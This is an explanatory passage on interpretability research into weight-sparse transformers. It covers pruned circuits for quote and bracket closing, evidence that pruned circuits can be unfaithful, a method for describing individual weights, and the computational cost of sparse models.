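Gao and colleagues treat every neuron, every query, key or value channel, and every read or write of a single residual stream coordinate as a node, and every non-zero weight as a connection between two nodes. To find the circuit for a task, they search for the smallest set of nodes that still does the task when all other nodes are fixed at their average values. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with the same overall prediction quality. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model severely harmed its performance on the task.

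### A value channel that stores the type of quote

One task is to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quote. Another has a positive output for a double quote and a negative one for a single quote.
2. Head 82 in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key. The query at the last position is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote.
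3. Value channel 0 of that head reads the second neuron's output.
4. The head writes this value at the last position. A positive value raises the score of the double quote and a negative one that of the single quote.

Channel 0 is a clear example of a value-output unit with a single, interpretable function. Its coefficient can be positive or negative, and both signs are meaningful. The unit gets the type of quote from the context, not from the weights. When Gao and colleagues held the query constant across all training text, the model's loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output.

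Only some nodes in the circuit have the same single meaning on general Python code as they do on the task.

### A value channel that counts brackets

A second circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. Value channel 12 of head 125 in layer 2 is active at opening brackets. The head's queries are close to zero, so it gives every earlier token the same attention, and the channel's coefficient is the average of the bracket signal over the text so far. The head writes this average to one stream coordinate as a measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 then promotes the double bracket only when the depth exceeds a fixed threshold.

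This mechanism has a weakness that follows from averaging. Suppose channel 12 has a value of 1 at every opening bracket and 0 elsewhere.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |

A threshold of 0.15 separates the two short lists but misclassifies the long one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and found it in the full model, which wrongly closed long nested lists with a single bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in a code comment before a flat list made the model close the list with two brackets. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists.

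Predicting errors on new inputs is stronger evidence than a word list or an ablation on the prompts used to find the unit. But this circuit is less tidy than the first. Gao and colleagues removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled two stream coordinates to compensate. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so it would be hard to find without the task as a guide.

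A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, uses three value channels across two heads. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and the other later uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

### When the pruned circuit differs from the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the method on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the effect was weaker on the third. But the circuits didn't always match what the full model does.

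One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. In the full model, a head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spreads its attention evenly over the text, because pruning removed all its query and key nodes. The circuit still works because the remaining value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. This selectivity is real, but in the full model the attention weights pick out the name. Other nodes changed their meaning after pruning.

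Drori also tested a nonsense version of the task, in which the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes was enough to get over 95% of the answers right, compared with about 10 for the real task. The search can therefore assemble a circuit for something the model never learned. In a task with two names, Drori pruned on examples where the names had different genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when the genders matched, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

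Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which Drori thinks might have given more faithful circuits. The results concern the search for circuits, not sparse training. Researchers should therefore check a value channel's role in the full model, as Gao and colleagues did for the long lists.

### Explaining single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has one describable function across all text, without choosing a task first. For each weight, they followed these steps:

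1. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most.
2. They gave those passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions. Each function is a guess at the positions where the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. They restored the weight only where the function said it mattered, and then only where it said the opposite.

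Let $E_0$ be the original model's error, $E_\varnothing$ the error without the weight, and $E_f$ the error when function $f$ decides where to restore it. The recovery is

$$1 - \frac{E_f - E_0}{E_\varnothing - E_0}.$$

If removing the weight raises the error by 10 units and restoring it at the selected positions reduces that increase to 1, the recovery is 0.9. A weight counted as explained if the recovery was at least 0.75 at the selected positions and at most 0.25 at all the others. The function also had to select no more than half of all positions, since selecting every position would always give full recovery.

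The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight passed only if its average score over ten new samples of text was reliably high.

| Model | Same text as the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
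| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Testing a description on the text that produced it can be misleading. In the first column, 12% of Pythia's weights seem to have a clear function, but almost none do on new text. Changing the language model shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

Some weights needed more context than others. One weight in the quote-closing circuit had a score of −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could use tokens up to eight positions back.

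Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled weights only from feed-forward layers and showed one attention weight as an illustration, so their percentages don't apply to value channels. Their method only requires removing one weight at a time, so it would also work on value and output matrices. Feed-forward neurons have definite coordinates even in dense models, yet almost none of the single weights in those models had a stable description. Using gates to fix the coordinates of a head's channels may likewise leave their individual connections unreadable unless the weights are also sparse. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test, and a description of when a weight matters doesn't explain what it computes.

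### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't fit that pattern. For a fixed total number of parameters, making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger with the same number of non-zero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

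They therefore tried to use a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They linked the two with "bridges", learned maps that translate between the models' residual streams before every layer. They changed a residual-stream coordinate that represents quote type in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. This steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The bridges connect the residual streams, so these tests provide no evidence that the dense model's value channels are readable.
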